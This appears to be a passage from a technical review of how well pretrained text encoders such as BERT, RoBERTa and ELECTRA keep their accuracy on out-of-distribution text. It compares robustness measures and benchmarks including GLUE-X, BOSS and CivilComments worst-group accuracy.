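A_S→S − A_S→T = (A_T→T − A_S→T) + (A_S→S − A_T→T)

The first part is the target drop, which is the performance lost by training on a domain other than the test domain. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two domains, measured using models trained on each.

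Hendrycks and colleagues also trained their models on IMDb, so their results allow this calculation.

| | Larger BERT | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on SST-2 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Trained and tested on IMDb | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| Generalisation gap | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Target drop | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Difference in difficulty | 0.7 | 1.3 |

IMDb is slightly harder, which accounts for almost half of RoBERTa's gap and about an eighth of BERT's. The shift itself lowered BERT's performance three times as much as RoBERTa's.

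RoBERTa's advantage is much smaller in the other direction. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, BERT scored 88.6%, a target drop of 5.0 points, and RoBERTa scored 91.0%, a target drop of 4.6 points. The large difference in the table therefore appears in only one direction of one pair of datasets. Averaging over both directions cancels the differences in difficulty, so the mean gap equals the mean target drop, which is 4.8 points for BERT and about 3 for RoBERTa.

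Differences in test-set difficulty can change the sign of the gap. In a reading-comprehension dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues split by newspaper, the smaller BERT scored 53.2 on CNN and 46.7 on the Daily Mail when trained on CNN articles. When trained on the Daily Mail, it scored 48.2 there and 51.8 on CNN. The gap is 6.5 points for the CNN-trained model and −3.6 for the Daily Mail-trained model because the Daily Mail questions were harder. The target drops, which compare the two models on the same test set, are 1.5 and 1.4 points, so the shift lowered scores by about the same amount in both directions.

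One weakness of the target drop is that its reference score, A_T→T, depends on the size and quality of the target domain's training set as well as on the difficulty of its texts. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain within a task the same amount of labelled data to control for training set size. The measure is also less useful in deployment than in research, because a developer with enough labelled target text to compute the drop could fine-tune on that text instead.

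Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 domain shifts and found that a large gap often reflected a move to a harder domain. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variance in the gap on natural language inference (NLI), which is MNLI's task, and 34% on sentiment analysis. Some of this follows from the definitions, because the difference in difficulty is one of the two parts of the gap. Still, the result means that the NLI domains differed more in difficulty than in how much the shift lowered performance.

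Human accuracy is another reference point. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of OOD test sets for the tasks in GLUE. For comparison with the models, people received instructions and a few ID examples, then labelled 1,000 texts from each OOD set. Their average score fell from 87.1% on ID text to about 80%, a relative decline of about 8%, while the fine-tuned models declined by 20% on average. The human scores for three of the eight tasks were provisional. But if people also lose accuracy, some of the models' decline probably comes from harder texts or different labelling rules.

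### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ID text are usually more accurate on OOD text too, so RoBERTa's higher IMDb score might follow from its higher SST-2 score. Effective robustness, a measure from research on image classifiers, subtracts the OOD accuracy that one would expect from a model's ID accuracy:

effective robustness = A_OOD − β(A_ID)

The function β is a baseline trend, usually a line or curve that researchers fit to the scores of many other models. A positive gap between a model's OOD accuracy and this baseline means the model does better on OOD text than its ID accuracy predicts.

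As an illustration, one can take the seven older classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on SST-2, which counted words or combined fixed word vectors. The best-fitting line through their scores is

β(a) = 0.885a + 3.9

The line predicts 86.7% accuracy on IMDb for a model with BERT's SST-2 accuracy of 93.6%. BERT scored 88.3%, so its effective robustness is +1.6 points. The line predicts 88.5% for RoBERTa, whose effective robustness is +4.3 points.

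These two values are only an illustration, because seven models are far too few. None of them scored above 87.5% on SST-2, so the line has to extend well beyond the data to reach either encoder. One of them, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word), scored 87.5% on SST-2 but only 78.0% on IMDb. Without it, the line is much steeper and the values are −2.3 for BERT and −0.2 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa is ahead of BERT with either line, but whether pretrained encoders are more or less robust than expected depends on whether the LSTM is included. A useful baseline requires many models whose ID accuracy is close to that of the encoders under study.

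### The worst group

All of these measures average over a test set, so a classifier can do well on them while failing on a small group of texts. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of a set of predefined groups:

A_worst = min_g A_g

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, uses this measure for CivilComments, a set of 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowdworkers marked each comment for toxicity and for mentions of demographic identities. For each of eight identities, such as "male", the benchmark divides the comments that mention it into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. A comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap.

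Measuring accuracy by label as well as identity reveals failures that accuracy by identity alone can miss. Suppose each of two identities is mentioned in 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments. The classifier wrongly flags 200 of the harmless comments that mention the first identity and misses 200 of the toxic comments that mention the second. Accuracy is 80% for both identities, even though the classifier silences people who mention the first and leaves people who mention the second exposed to abuse. When accuracy is also divided by label, it falls to 60% for harmless comments that mention the first identity and toxic comments that mention the second.

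Not every paper divides the groups this way. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which describes a toxicity-scoring service, reports the worst accuracy over eight subpopulations. If each subpopulation includes all comments about one identity, the result can't be lower than the worst of the 16 groups, because an identity's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on its toxic and harmless comments. In the example above, it would be 80% instead of 60%. The paper compares its models with earlier results for DistilBERT, and if those results use 16 groups, the comparison favours the new models. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses the 16-group definition.

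A classifier with high average accuracy can still have low accuracy on its worst group. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compares several training methods on CivilComments, and standard training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. The fine-tuning data include comments that mention every identity, so the shift is only in the mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is therefore not evidence of accuracy on text from an unfamiliar source. It is also noisy when groups are small. For a group of 500 comments and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points, and the group with the lowest score tends to be one that scored low partly by chance.

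Researchers can also report the worst case across domains. Calderon and colleagues trained the larger RoBERTa on each of six sentiment domains (five product categories and airline reviews) and tested it on the others. The average gap was 3.0 points of F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections. The gap for the worst pair of domains was 13.9 points, and the largest target drop was 19.8.

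### When the measures disagree

In the film-review example, every measure favoured RoBERTa over BERT, but the measures can rank models differently. Yang and colleagues ranked 19 fine-tuned models by both OOD accuracy and relative decline. The smallest T5, a 61-million-weight Google model that writes its answers as text, came 12th by OOD accuracy but 5th by relative decline. The 110-million-weight ELECTRA came 8th by OOD accuracy but 15th by relative decline.

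| Model | ID score | OOD score | Gap | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest | 80.35 | 65.43 | 14.92 | 18.57% |
| ELECTRA, 110M | 85.92 | 67.78 | 18.14 | 21.11% |

T5's score fell less than ELECTRA's under the shift because it started lower. T5 scored 5.6 points below ELECTRA on in-distribution data and was still 2.4 points behind after the shift. ELECTRA is therefore the better choice of the two for unfamiliar text, although a paper that reported only relative decline would make T5 look safer.

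How researchers average over tasks also affects the ranking. The smallest ELECTRA had a higher OOD average (65.1) than the smaller XLNet (64.6), another pretrained transformer, but XLNet did better on five of the eight tasks. ELECTRA's average was higher mainly because it scored 9 points more on judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task where nearly all the models did badly and their scores varied widely. Yang and colleagues also report each model's average rank across the tasks, and XLNet does better by that measure.

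### Splitting a dataset or pairing two

One way to build an OOD test is to split a dataset by its metadata, such as the product category of a review or the newspaper that published an article. The labels on both sides usually come from the same procedure, which makes the results easier to interpret, but the two sides may barely differ. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on reviews of American restaurants, it scored 90.8% on other American restaurants and between 91.0% and 92.0% on Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones. This may mean that BERT is robust, or only that reviews of different cuisines use similar language. Metadata splits can also produce large shifts, and BERT did struggle when it was trained on reviews of baby clothing and tested on reviews of music.

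Another way is to train on one dataset and test on another that different people collected for the same task, such as SST-2 and IMDb. This usually gives a larger shift in style and length, but the labeling method may also differ. SST-2's labels come from annotators who judged the sentiment of sentences, while IMDb's come from the star ratings that reviewers gave the films. A reviewer may complain at length about the dialogue and still give the film eight stars out of ten. If a classifier labels that review negative, the error has little to do with unfamiliar text.

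### Selecting for dissimilarity and difficulty: BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that researchers had mostly chosen test sets for their popularity, and that many of the resulting shifts were too mild. They proposed a selection procedure and used it to build BOSS, a benchmark with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets for each of five tasks.

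For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues began with seven datasets and aligned them to three classes (positive, negative and neutral). The training set had to be large and varied. IMDb and DSC (product reviews) have no neutral class, so a model trained on them could not learn one. SemEval (tweets) and SST had too few examples per class. The remaining candidates were Amazon, Yelp and DynaSent, whose sentences were chosen or written to be difficult for existing models. Yuan and colleagues picked Amazon, whose reviews cover 29 product categories, and noted that it is more varied than Yelp.

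They then measured how similar the datasets are. SimCSE, in this case a RoBERTa model trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors, turned each text x into a vector e(x). The average over a dataset D with n texts is

μ_D = (1/n) Σ_x e(x)

and the similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their averages, multiplied by 100:

similarity(D, D′) = 100 × (μ_D · μ_D′) / (‖μ_D‖ ‖μ_D′‖)

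SST and IMDb scored 84.62, one of the highest values for any pair. Yuan and colleagues took this as evidence that the standard film-review test involves hardly any shift.

Finally, they trained T5-large on Amazon and tested it on every candidate dataset. They chose at most one dataset from each type of source, giving priority to dissimilar datasets on which accuracy fell sharply.

| Dataset | Source | Classes | Average length | Similarity to Amazon | T5 accuracy | Role in BOSS |
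|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.94 | Training and ID test |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63 | None |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 3 | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38 | OOD test |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25 | None |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69 | None |
| SST | Film reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16 | OOD test |
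| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90 | OOD test |

Accuracy fell by 43.6 points on DynaSent and by 41.0 points on SemEval, far more than in the older tests. These losses show that sentiment classifiers do not work well on every kind of text.

The similarity scores explain little of this pattern. T5 did worst on DynaSent, which is the second most similar dataset to Amazon, although Yuan and colleagues describe its similarity as low. DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity of 88.99, higher than that of SST and IMDb, yet T5 scored 89.25% on Yelp and 47.38% on DynaSent. An average vector mostly reflects what the texts are about and contains little information about whether the sentiment in each one is easy to recognise.

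### Do large drops mean large shifts?

Choosing test sets that produce large drops in accuracy also favours those with faulty labels. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 91% of the time and is equally accurate on a new dataset. If a random 10% of the new labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 83%. This apparent drop of 8 points would make the dataset look harder than one with clean labels and a real drop of 5 points. Yuan and colleagues guarded against this in one toxicity test, which they created by altering comments, by having three annotators remove examples whose meaning or label no longer held. The BOSS selection rule has no step for estimating label noise in existing datasets.

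Different labelling conventions could cause an even larger drop. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means a three-star review, which often mixes praise and complaint. A neutral tweet may express no opinion, such as one announcing a concert date. A model that has learned Amazon's neutral class perfectly might still not classify that tweet as neutral. Better pretraining could not be expected to solve this, because the labelling rule itself would have changed.

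Converting the classes also changed the difficulty of the tests. Yuan and colleagues dropped Amazon's two- and four-star reviews, which removed many borderline cases and probably raised the ID score. The SemEval tweets had no such intermediate classes to drop. DSC and IMDb have no neutral examples, and they are the only datasets on which T5 scored higher than on Amazon. The missing class may therefore explain much of the high accuracy on IMDb, which Yuan and colleagues cite as a sign that earlier tests were too easy.

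Length is another possible cause, since a short text gives a classifier less evidence whatever its source. The three OOD tests all average fewer than 20 words per text, while the other datasets average between 55 and 229.

Training T5 on DynaSent and on SemEval would help to separate these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues do not report those scores. Their results for large generative models are a rough substitute. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 79.10 on DynaSent and 66.79 on SemEval when its prompt included examples from the target dataset. DynaSent's labels are therefore fairly predictable, and much of T5's drop in score there looks like a real failure to generalise. The SemEval result is less clear, since no model in the study reached 70. The generative models' pretraining data may also have included some of these texts, which would make the tests look easier than they are.

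Yuan and colleagues, who introduced BOSS, thought existing tests were too easy. In work that appeared the same month, Calderon and colleagues thought the field's reliance on hard tests exaggerated the robustness problem. Both can be right, because a benchmark selected for large drops can reveal where classifiers fail, but measuring how much accuracy they typically lose requires shifts chosen without looking at the scores.

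### Do different test sets agree?

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* whether good performance on one OOD test predicts good performance on another. They fine-tuned generative models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one of two NLI datasets, and tested each model on seven other NLI datasets at intervals during fine-tuning. They removed all examples labelled "neutral" to avoid differences in labelling rules.

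At each checkpoint t and for each OOD dataset d, they calculated how far accuracy was above or below the value predicted from ID accuracy:

e_t^d = A_t^d − f^d(A_t^ID)

This residual has the same form as effective robustness, except that the baseline f^d comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of from other models. The residuals were then correlated between pairs of test sets. A positive correlation means that a model that does unexpectedly well on one set tends to do so on the other.

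The results showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the results were no more consistent for larger models. Accuracy also varied widely between test sets. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, scored 86.0% on MNLI. It scored only 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled word order, where guessing would give 50%.

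The experiments included no BERT-style encoders, and most of the results come from models fine-tuned on only 128 examples. They also compared checkpoints within fine-tuning runs, so they did not directly test whether a group of encoders would rank in the same order on two datasets. But they are a good reason not to call an encoder robust based on one test set.

Hendrycks and colleagues' results show a similar disagreement between BERT and RoBERTa. On film reviews, RoBERTa had the smaller gap. When they trained the larger versions of both on reviews of American restaurants, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 2.2 points on Chinese restaurants and 1.2 on Italian ones, and rose by 0.4 on Japanese ones. BERT's fell by 0.4 points on Chinese restaurants and rose by 0.2 on Italian ones and 1.2 on Japanese ones. Measured by the gap, BERT was more robust in this experiment, although RoBERTa was still slightly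 more accurate on all three cuisines. The encoders' scores here all differ by multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests test sets of 500 reviews. At that size, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

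## Do better-pretrained encoders lose less accuracy on new text?

Pretrained encoders usually lose less accuracy on new text than earlier classifiers do, and on some tests the difference is very large. The encoders differ less from one another. RoBERTa and ELECTRA score higher than BERT on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) text, and their ID scores predict most of their OOD advantage.

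### Encoders against older classifiers

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues compared both kinds of model on seven datasets. Four contain reviews to classify by sentiment: SST-2 and IMDb for films, Yelp for restaurants and Amazon for products. The other three are MNLI; ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset of news articles; and STS-B, in which a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning.

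They tested thirteen models. The simplest is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Six others start from word2vec or GloVe word vectors, which were learned from unlabelled text. These six average the vectors or feed them to an LSTM or a convolutional network (ConvNet), which detects short patterns of words. They are partly pretrained, but a word has the same vector in every sentence, and the network that combines the vectors is trained from scratch. They tested DocQA, an older question-answering system, only on ReCoRD. The pretrained encoders are DistilBERT, ALBERT, both sizes of BERT and the larger RoBERTa.

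The largest differences appeared on STS-B. The score is 100 times the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, so a score near zero means the ratings are unrelated. Each cell in the table gives the ID score followed by the OOD score.

| Training → test text | LSTM, word2vec | ConvNet, word2vec | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
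| Video captions → image captions | 85.9 → 45.6 | 85.0 → 54.3 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| News paraphrases → headlines | 46.7 → 10.3 | 49.8 → 23.7 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 81.6 → 71.7 | 86.8 → 83.9 |

In the first row, the LSTM lost 37.4 points, the smaller BERT lost 2.3 and RoBERTa lost none. RoBERTa had the smallest loss of the five models in every row, but it lost 15.8 points when trained on headlines and tested on news paraphrases. Part of that loss occurred because the paraphrases are harder to classify, since a RoBERTa model trained on them scored only 86.8. The other 11.3 points are the target drop, the loss from training on a different source.

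On film reviews, the result depends on which dataset the models are trained on. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the word2vec LSTM lost about 26 points, while the larger BERT lost about 4 and RoBERTa about 3. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, a ConvNet with GloVe vectors lost 3.8 points, less than either size of BERT.

BERT had no such advantage on ReCoRD. The change of newspaper lowered DocQA's score by about 1.6 points, averaged over both directions to cancel differences in difficulty. RoBERTa's score did not fall, but both sizes of BERT lost about as much as DocQA, though they answered far more questions correctly.

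The Yelp results are similar. Hendrycks and colleagues trained each model on reviews of one cuisine and tested it on three others, for 12 combinations of training and test cuisine. The average accuracy gap was 0.8 points for the word2vec LSTM and the smaller BERT, and 0.9 for the larger BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa had a smaller gap than both BERT models in only four of the 12 combinations and tied for the smallest in a fifth. It was still the most accurate model on the unfamiliar cuisines, at about 92%, compared with about 88% for the LSTM. When the shift is this mild, pretraining seems to raise accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text by about the same amount.

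The other two datasets add little to the comparison with older models, because Hendrycks and colleagues give MNLI scores only for encoders and Amazon scores only for the smaller BERT. On MNLI, the scores of the four encoders they list each changed by less than 2 points between telephone transcripts and other kinds of text. They report no repeated training runs for any of these scores, so small differences between encoders could be due to chance, but the LSTMs' losses on STS-B are too large for chance to explain.

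### A wider comparison: GLUE-X

GLUE-X covers more tasks and encoders. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model only on the ordinary training data for eight GLUE tasks, then tested it on 15 out-of-distribution datasets.

| Task | ID dataset | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart |
| Grammatical acceptability | CoLA | Grammar Test |
| Sentence similarity | STS-B | SICK |
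| Inference between sentences | MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK |
| Whether a passage answers a question | QNLI | NewsQA, converted |
| Whether one text follows from another | RTE | SciTail, HANS |
| Paraphrase | MRPC | QQP, Twitter |
| Paraphrase | QQP | MRPC, Twitter |

The shifts vary in severity. MNLI mismatched comes from the same project as MNLI and differs mainly in genre. Yuan and colleagues left it out of BOSS because they considered it too similar. HANS is a challenge set designed to make classifiers fail if they rely on word overlap between the two sentences. An average over these sets therefore mixes a change of genre with a test for one shortcut.

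On average, the 19 fine-tuned models score 20% lower on OOD text than on ID text, a drop of 16.8 points from 84.0 to 67.2. The table gives the results for the main encoders.

| Encoder | ID average | OOD average | Gap | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, larger | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.56 | 16.33% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 87.83 | 71.62 | 16.21 | 18.46% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 85.27 | 68.73 | 16.54 | 19.40% |
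| BERT, larger | 83.26 | 65.80 | 17.46 | 20.97% |
| BERT, smaller | 82.08 | 64.10 | 17.98 | 21.91% |

The order is the same on every measure in the table. RoBERTa also outscored the BERT model of similar size on the OOD sets for all eight tasks, so its advantage does not come from one unusual dataset. For the larger models, its lead ranged from 0.9 points on QNLI to 12.9 on RTE.

ELECTRA's lead over RoBERTa is less consistent. The larger ELECTRA had the best OOD score of any model on four tasks, the largest T5 in the comparison on three, and the larger XLNet on one. About half of ELECTRA's 3-point lead comes from the grammar task, where it scored 37.85 and RoBERTa scored 25.90.

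The paper gives two versions of the human OOD average, 81.3 in the introduction and 80.14 in the results table. The second matches the human scores for the individual tasks, and the larger ELECTRA scored 5.5 points below it. Nearly half of this gap again comes from grammar, where people scored 58.98. The best models scored higher than people on sentiment, sentence similarity and QNLI.

### Predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy

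In GLUE-X, encoders with higher ID averages usually have higher OOD averages too. If that relationship were reliable, a developer could predict how well a classifier would do on new text without collecting labels for it. Yuan and colleagues studied how the two scores change together on BOSS by varying the model size and the numbers of training steps, labelled examples and trainable weights. They plotted each resulting model's OOD performance against its ID performance. They used T5 for four of the tasks and DeBERTa for named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and the like).

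The most common pattern was a rising straight line. It appeared in every test of sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition, and in most tests of toxicity detection. When the pattern holds, measuring a few models is enough to predict another model's OOD score from its ID score. The slopes were below 1, so OOD accuracy rose more slowly than ID accuracy. With a slope of 0.6, for example, raising ID accuracy from 80% to 90% would add 6 points to OOD accuracy and 4 points to the gap between them.

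For questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage, Yuan and colleagues found that OOD performance rose along two straight segments, slowly at first and much faster after a turning point. A forecast based only on weak models would therefore underestimate strong ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts specific to the training dataset, and only later learn more of the task itself.

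In most of the natural language inference (NLI) tests, OOD accuracy followed a V shape, falling as ID accuracy rose and then rising after a turning point. Extrapolating from weak models would therefore predict the wrong direction for strong ones. Yuan and colleagues again suspect shortcuts, in this case words shared between the two sentences, which a mid-level model may exploit more than a weak one.

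In the main example of the V, the models trained on MNLI scored roughly between 28% and 38% on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to mislead NLI models. Random guessing among the three classes would score about 33%, so most of the V lies close to chance. The rise at its right-hand end has better support. T5-large scored 89.4% on MNLI and 36.2% on ANLI, while a T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 90.6% and 46.0%. The larger model thus gained 1.2 points in ID accuracy and almost 10 in OOD accuracy.

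Results on one toxicity test set, AdvCivil, fitted none of these patterns, because OOD accuracy fell steadily as ID accuracy rose. AdvCivil contains comments that a program had altered with typos and distracting sentences to fool a classifier. Yuan and colleagues think that ID accuracy rose because the models relied more on cues that the program had removed.

The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still presents BOSS as a notable attempt at a harder OOD test. But the BOSS plots mostly show how T5's scores change with model size or more training. They do not compare BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, so they do not show whether one encoder can have a better OOD score than another with the same ID score.

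### Along the trend or above it?

Better pretraining could raise a classifier's OOD accuracy in two ways. It could raise ID accuracy, with OOD accuracy rising only as much as the usual trend between the two predicts. Any other method that raised ID accuracy by the same amount would then be just as useful on new text. Pretraining could also raise OOD accuracy above that trend. Effective robustness measures this second kind of gain, which ID accuracy alone would not show.

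The clearest evidence on such trends comes from images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on original and shifted test sets. The points often formed an almost perfect line after a change of scale. The scale uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On several shifts, Miller and colleagues found

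Φ⁻¹(A_OOD) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(A_ID) + b

with the same a and b for very different models. For one pair of image datasets, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Other shifts showed no clear line. On images of tissue from a new hospital, for instance, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the OOD test.

A simple case shows how a common line can arise. Suppose that two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally frequent, and each input is yμ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 predicts the sign of θ · x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ · μ / σ). The shift then replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. Substituting these values gives

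Φ⁻¹(A_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A_ID) + (β/γσ) · θ · Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any direction chosen independently of it. For classifiers trained only on ID data, θ · Δ is therefore close to zero, and they all fall near one line with slope α/γ. But pretraining data may contain information about Δ, so a pretrained classifier could have a clearly positive θ · Δ and lie above the line. In text classification, this might happen if the shift is from critics' reviews to informal ones and the pretraining corpus includes many informal posts.

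The formula also shows why a smaller gap is weak evidence of an advantage beyond ID accuracy. With a slope of 0.7 and θ · Δ equal to zero, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%, and one with 95% ID accuracy has about 87.5%. The gap shrinks from 8.5 to 7.5 points although both classifiers are exactly on the trend.

Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varied by dataset. On small everyday images and on satellite images, pretraining improved both ID and OOD accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two as networks trained from scratch. On photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations, the pretrained models followed a different line. They conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helped with unfamiliar camera angles but not with satellite images,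 which are always taken from above. If so, pretraining improves OOD accuracy beyond what the gain in ID accuracy predicts only when its data cover the kind of variation that the shift introduces.

The film review results in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison suggest that encoders can score higher on OOD text than the trend among older models would predict from their ID accuracy. An LSTM with GloVe vectors, trained on IMDb, scored 91.3% on IMDb and 79.9% on SST-2, while the smaller BERT scored 91.8% and 87.6%. The gap between the two models was therefore 0.5 points on ID text and 7.7 points on OOD text. From this, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that higher accuracy alone does not explain why pretrained models are more robust. Their STS-B results are harder to interpret because the encoders' ID scores are far above those of the older models, so the best available trend has to be extended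 well beyond its data.

The differences among pretrained models look more like different positions on a single trend. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other datasets drawn from sources such as newspapers, Reddit, product reviews, school exams and medical articles. The encoders included BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and two relatives designed around phrases instead of single words, SpanBERT and Splinter.

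When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned these encoders to mark the start and end of the answer, all of them followed the same trend, as did generative models with the same kind of output layer. An encoder with a higher SQuAD score usually did better on the other datasets, by about as much as its SQuAD score predicted. Higher SQuAD scores brought smaller gains on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, than on most other datasets. On DROP, scores rose quickly only after models passed about 70 on SQuAD, much like the turning point that Yuan and colleagues found.

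Models that answered without fine-tuning, either with no SQuAD examples or with a few in their input, were well above the trend. The best model given examples in its input matched the best fine-tuned model on the OOD datasets, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Among models fine-tuned on only a few examples, those that learned to mark the start and end of the answer stayed close to the trend, while those that learned to write the answer as text were above it. For several GPT models, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score but reduced effective robustness. Pretraining may therefore give a model an advantage on new text that fine-tuning partly removes.

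Awadalla and colleagues fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models, all of them pretrained, so the group's average effective robustness is about zero by construction. BERT, RoBERTa and their relatives hardly differ in robustness once SQuAD scores are taken into account, but this does not mean that pretraining gives no advantage over training from scratch. The models also had different pretraining corpora, and most data points come from a single fine-tuning run, though repeated runs of the larger RoBERTa showed similar robustness on average.

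GLUE-X allows a similar check on classification. Across its 19 fine-tuned models, each additional point of average ID score goes with about 1.2 more points of average OOD score, and this linear fit explains 93% of the variation in OOD averages. The larger RoBERTa leads the larger BERT by 4.6 points on ID text, so the fit predicts a lead of 5.5 points on OOD text, and the actual lead is 5.8. The remaining difference of about 0.4 points could reflect greater effective robustness, but it is too small to interpret.

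ELECTRA is more variable, with its larger version 1.2 points above the line and its 110-million-weight version 1.7 points below it. These are averages over different tasks and measures, and results on individual tasks can differ. On MRPC, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores, perhaps because there were too few test examples. Overall, as in the question-answering results, better-pretrained encoders are more accurate on new text, mainly because they are better at the task in general.

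Neither GLUE-X nor Awadalla and colleagues' study included DeBERTaV3, and ModernBERT appeared after both. If newer encoders follow the same trend, their ID gains should carry over to new text reasonably well. To test whether they also gain effective robustness, researchers would need to compare their accuracy on several OOD datasets with that of older encoders that have similar ID accuracy.

### When the training labels are wrong

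In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) seem to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues. They used ten of the same models, including both sizes of BERT and the larger RoBERTa, and found that the pretrained encoders were less robust than LSTMs and some simpler models. But they tested robustness to wrong labels in the fine-tuning data. They randomly flipped 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the labels in the SST-2 or IMDb training data and left the evaluation data unchanged. The reviews still came from the same source, so the experiment doesn't show how the models respond to unfamiliar text.

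With correct labels, the best encoder scored 94.3% and the best LSTM 86.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, these figures fell to 80.4% and 82.9%. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and every kind of model scored close to chance. Above 50%, accuracy rose again, because flipping 90% of the labels is the same as swapping the names of the two classes and then flipping 10%. The reported accuracies evidently correct for this swap, since the best encoder scored 94.0% with 90% of the labels flipped.

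One explanation for the encoders' larger loss is that a network with hundreds of millions of adjustable weights can memorise individual wrong labels, while a smaller model has to learn a general rule. The results are too inconsistent to establish this. Mishra and colleagues write that the transformers were more accurate than the other models at every noise level, but in their comparison by model type, the LSTMs were more accurate at 30% and 70% noise. In a separate table of each model's highest accuracy, RoBERTa reached 88.7% at 30% noise, ahead of both LSTMs. RoBERTa also scored 94.0% at 90% noise but only 50.9% at 70%, which is close enough to chance to suggest a failed training run.

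Their robustness measure also penalizes accurate models. It divides each change in the percentage of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy, then averages the results. From 0% to 30% noise, the best LSTM lost 3.3 points, which gives a value of about 9, while the best encoder lost 13.9 points, which gives about 2.2. At 50% noise, however, all models fall to chance, so a model that starts with higher accuracy loses more. The word2vec model that sums its vectors scored as the most robust because its accuracy stayed near 80% at every noise level except 50%.

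Wrong labels can still affect performance on new text. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label, can reverse the usual relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. They also prove conditions under which a linear classifier's OOD error must be large. Under those conditions, a developer who chose the encoder with the highest ID accuracy could get one of the least accurate on new text.

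## Does more varied pretraining data make a classifier more robust?

Experiments that vary only the pretraining text give mixed results on whether more varied text makes a classifier more robust. RoBERTa usually scores higher than BERT on new text, and people often attribute this to its larger and more varied pretraining text. That explanation is plausible, but comparing the two models cannot confirm it because they also differ in other ways. The clearest gains in accuracy come from pretraining on text that resembles what the classifier will receive.

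### The argument from RoBERTa

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger and more diverse pretraining data can improve robustness. They had found RoBERTa more robust than the larger BERT, and noted that the amount of pretraining data was one of the biggest differences between the two. They also cited research on images, where more varied training data had helped models handle unfamiliar pictures.

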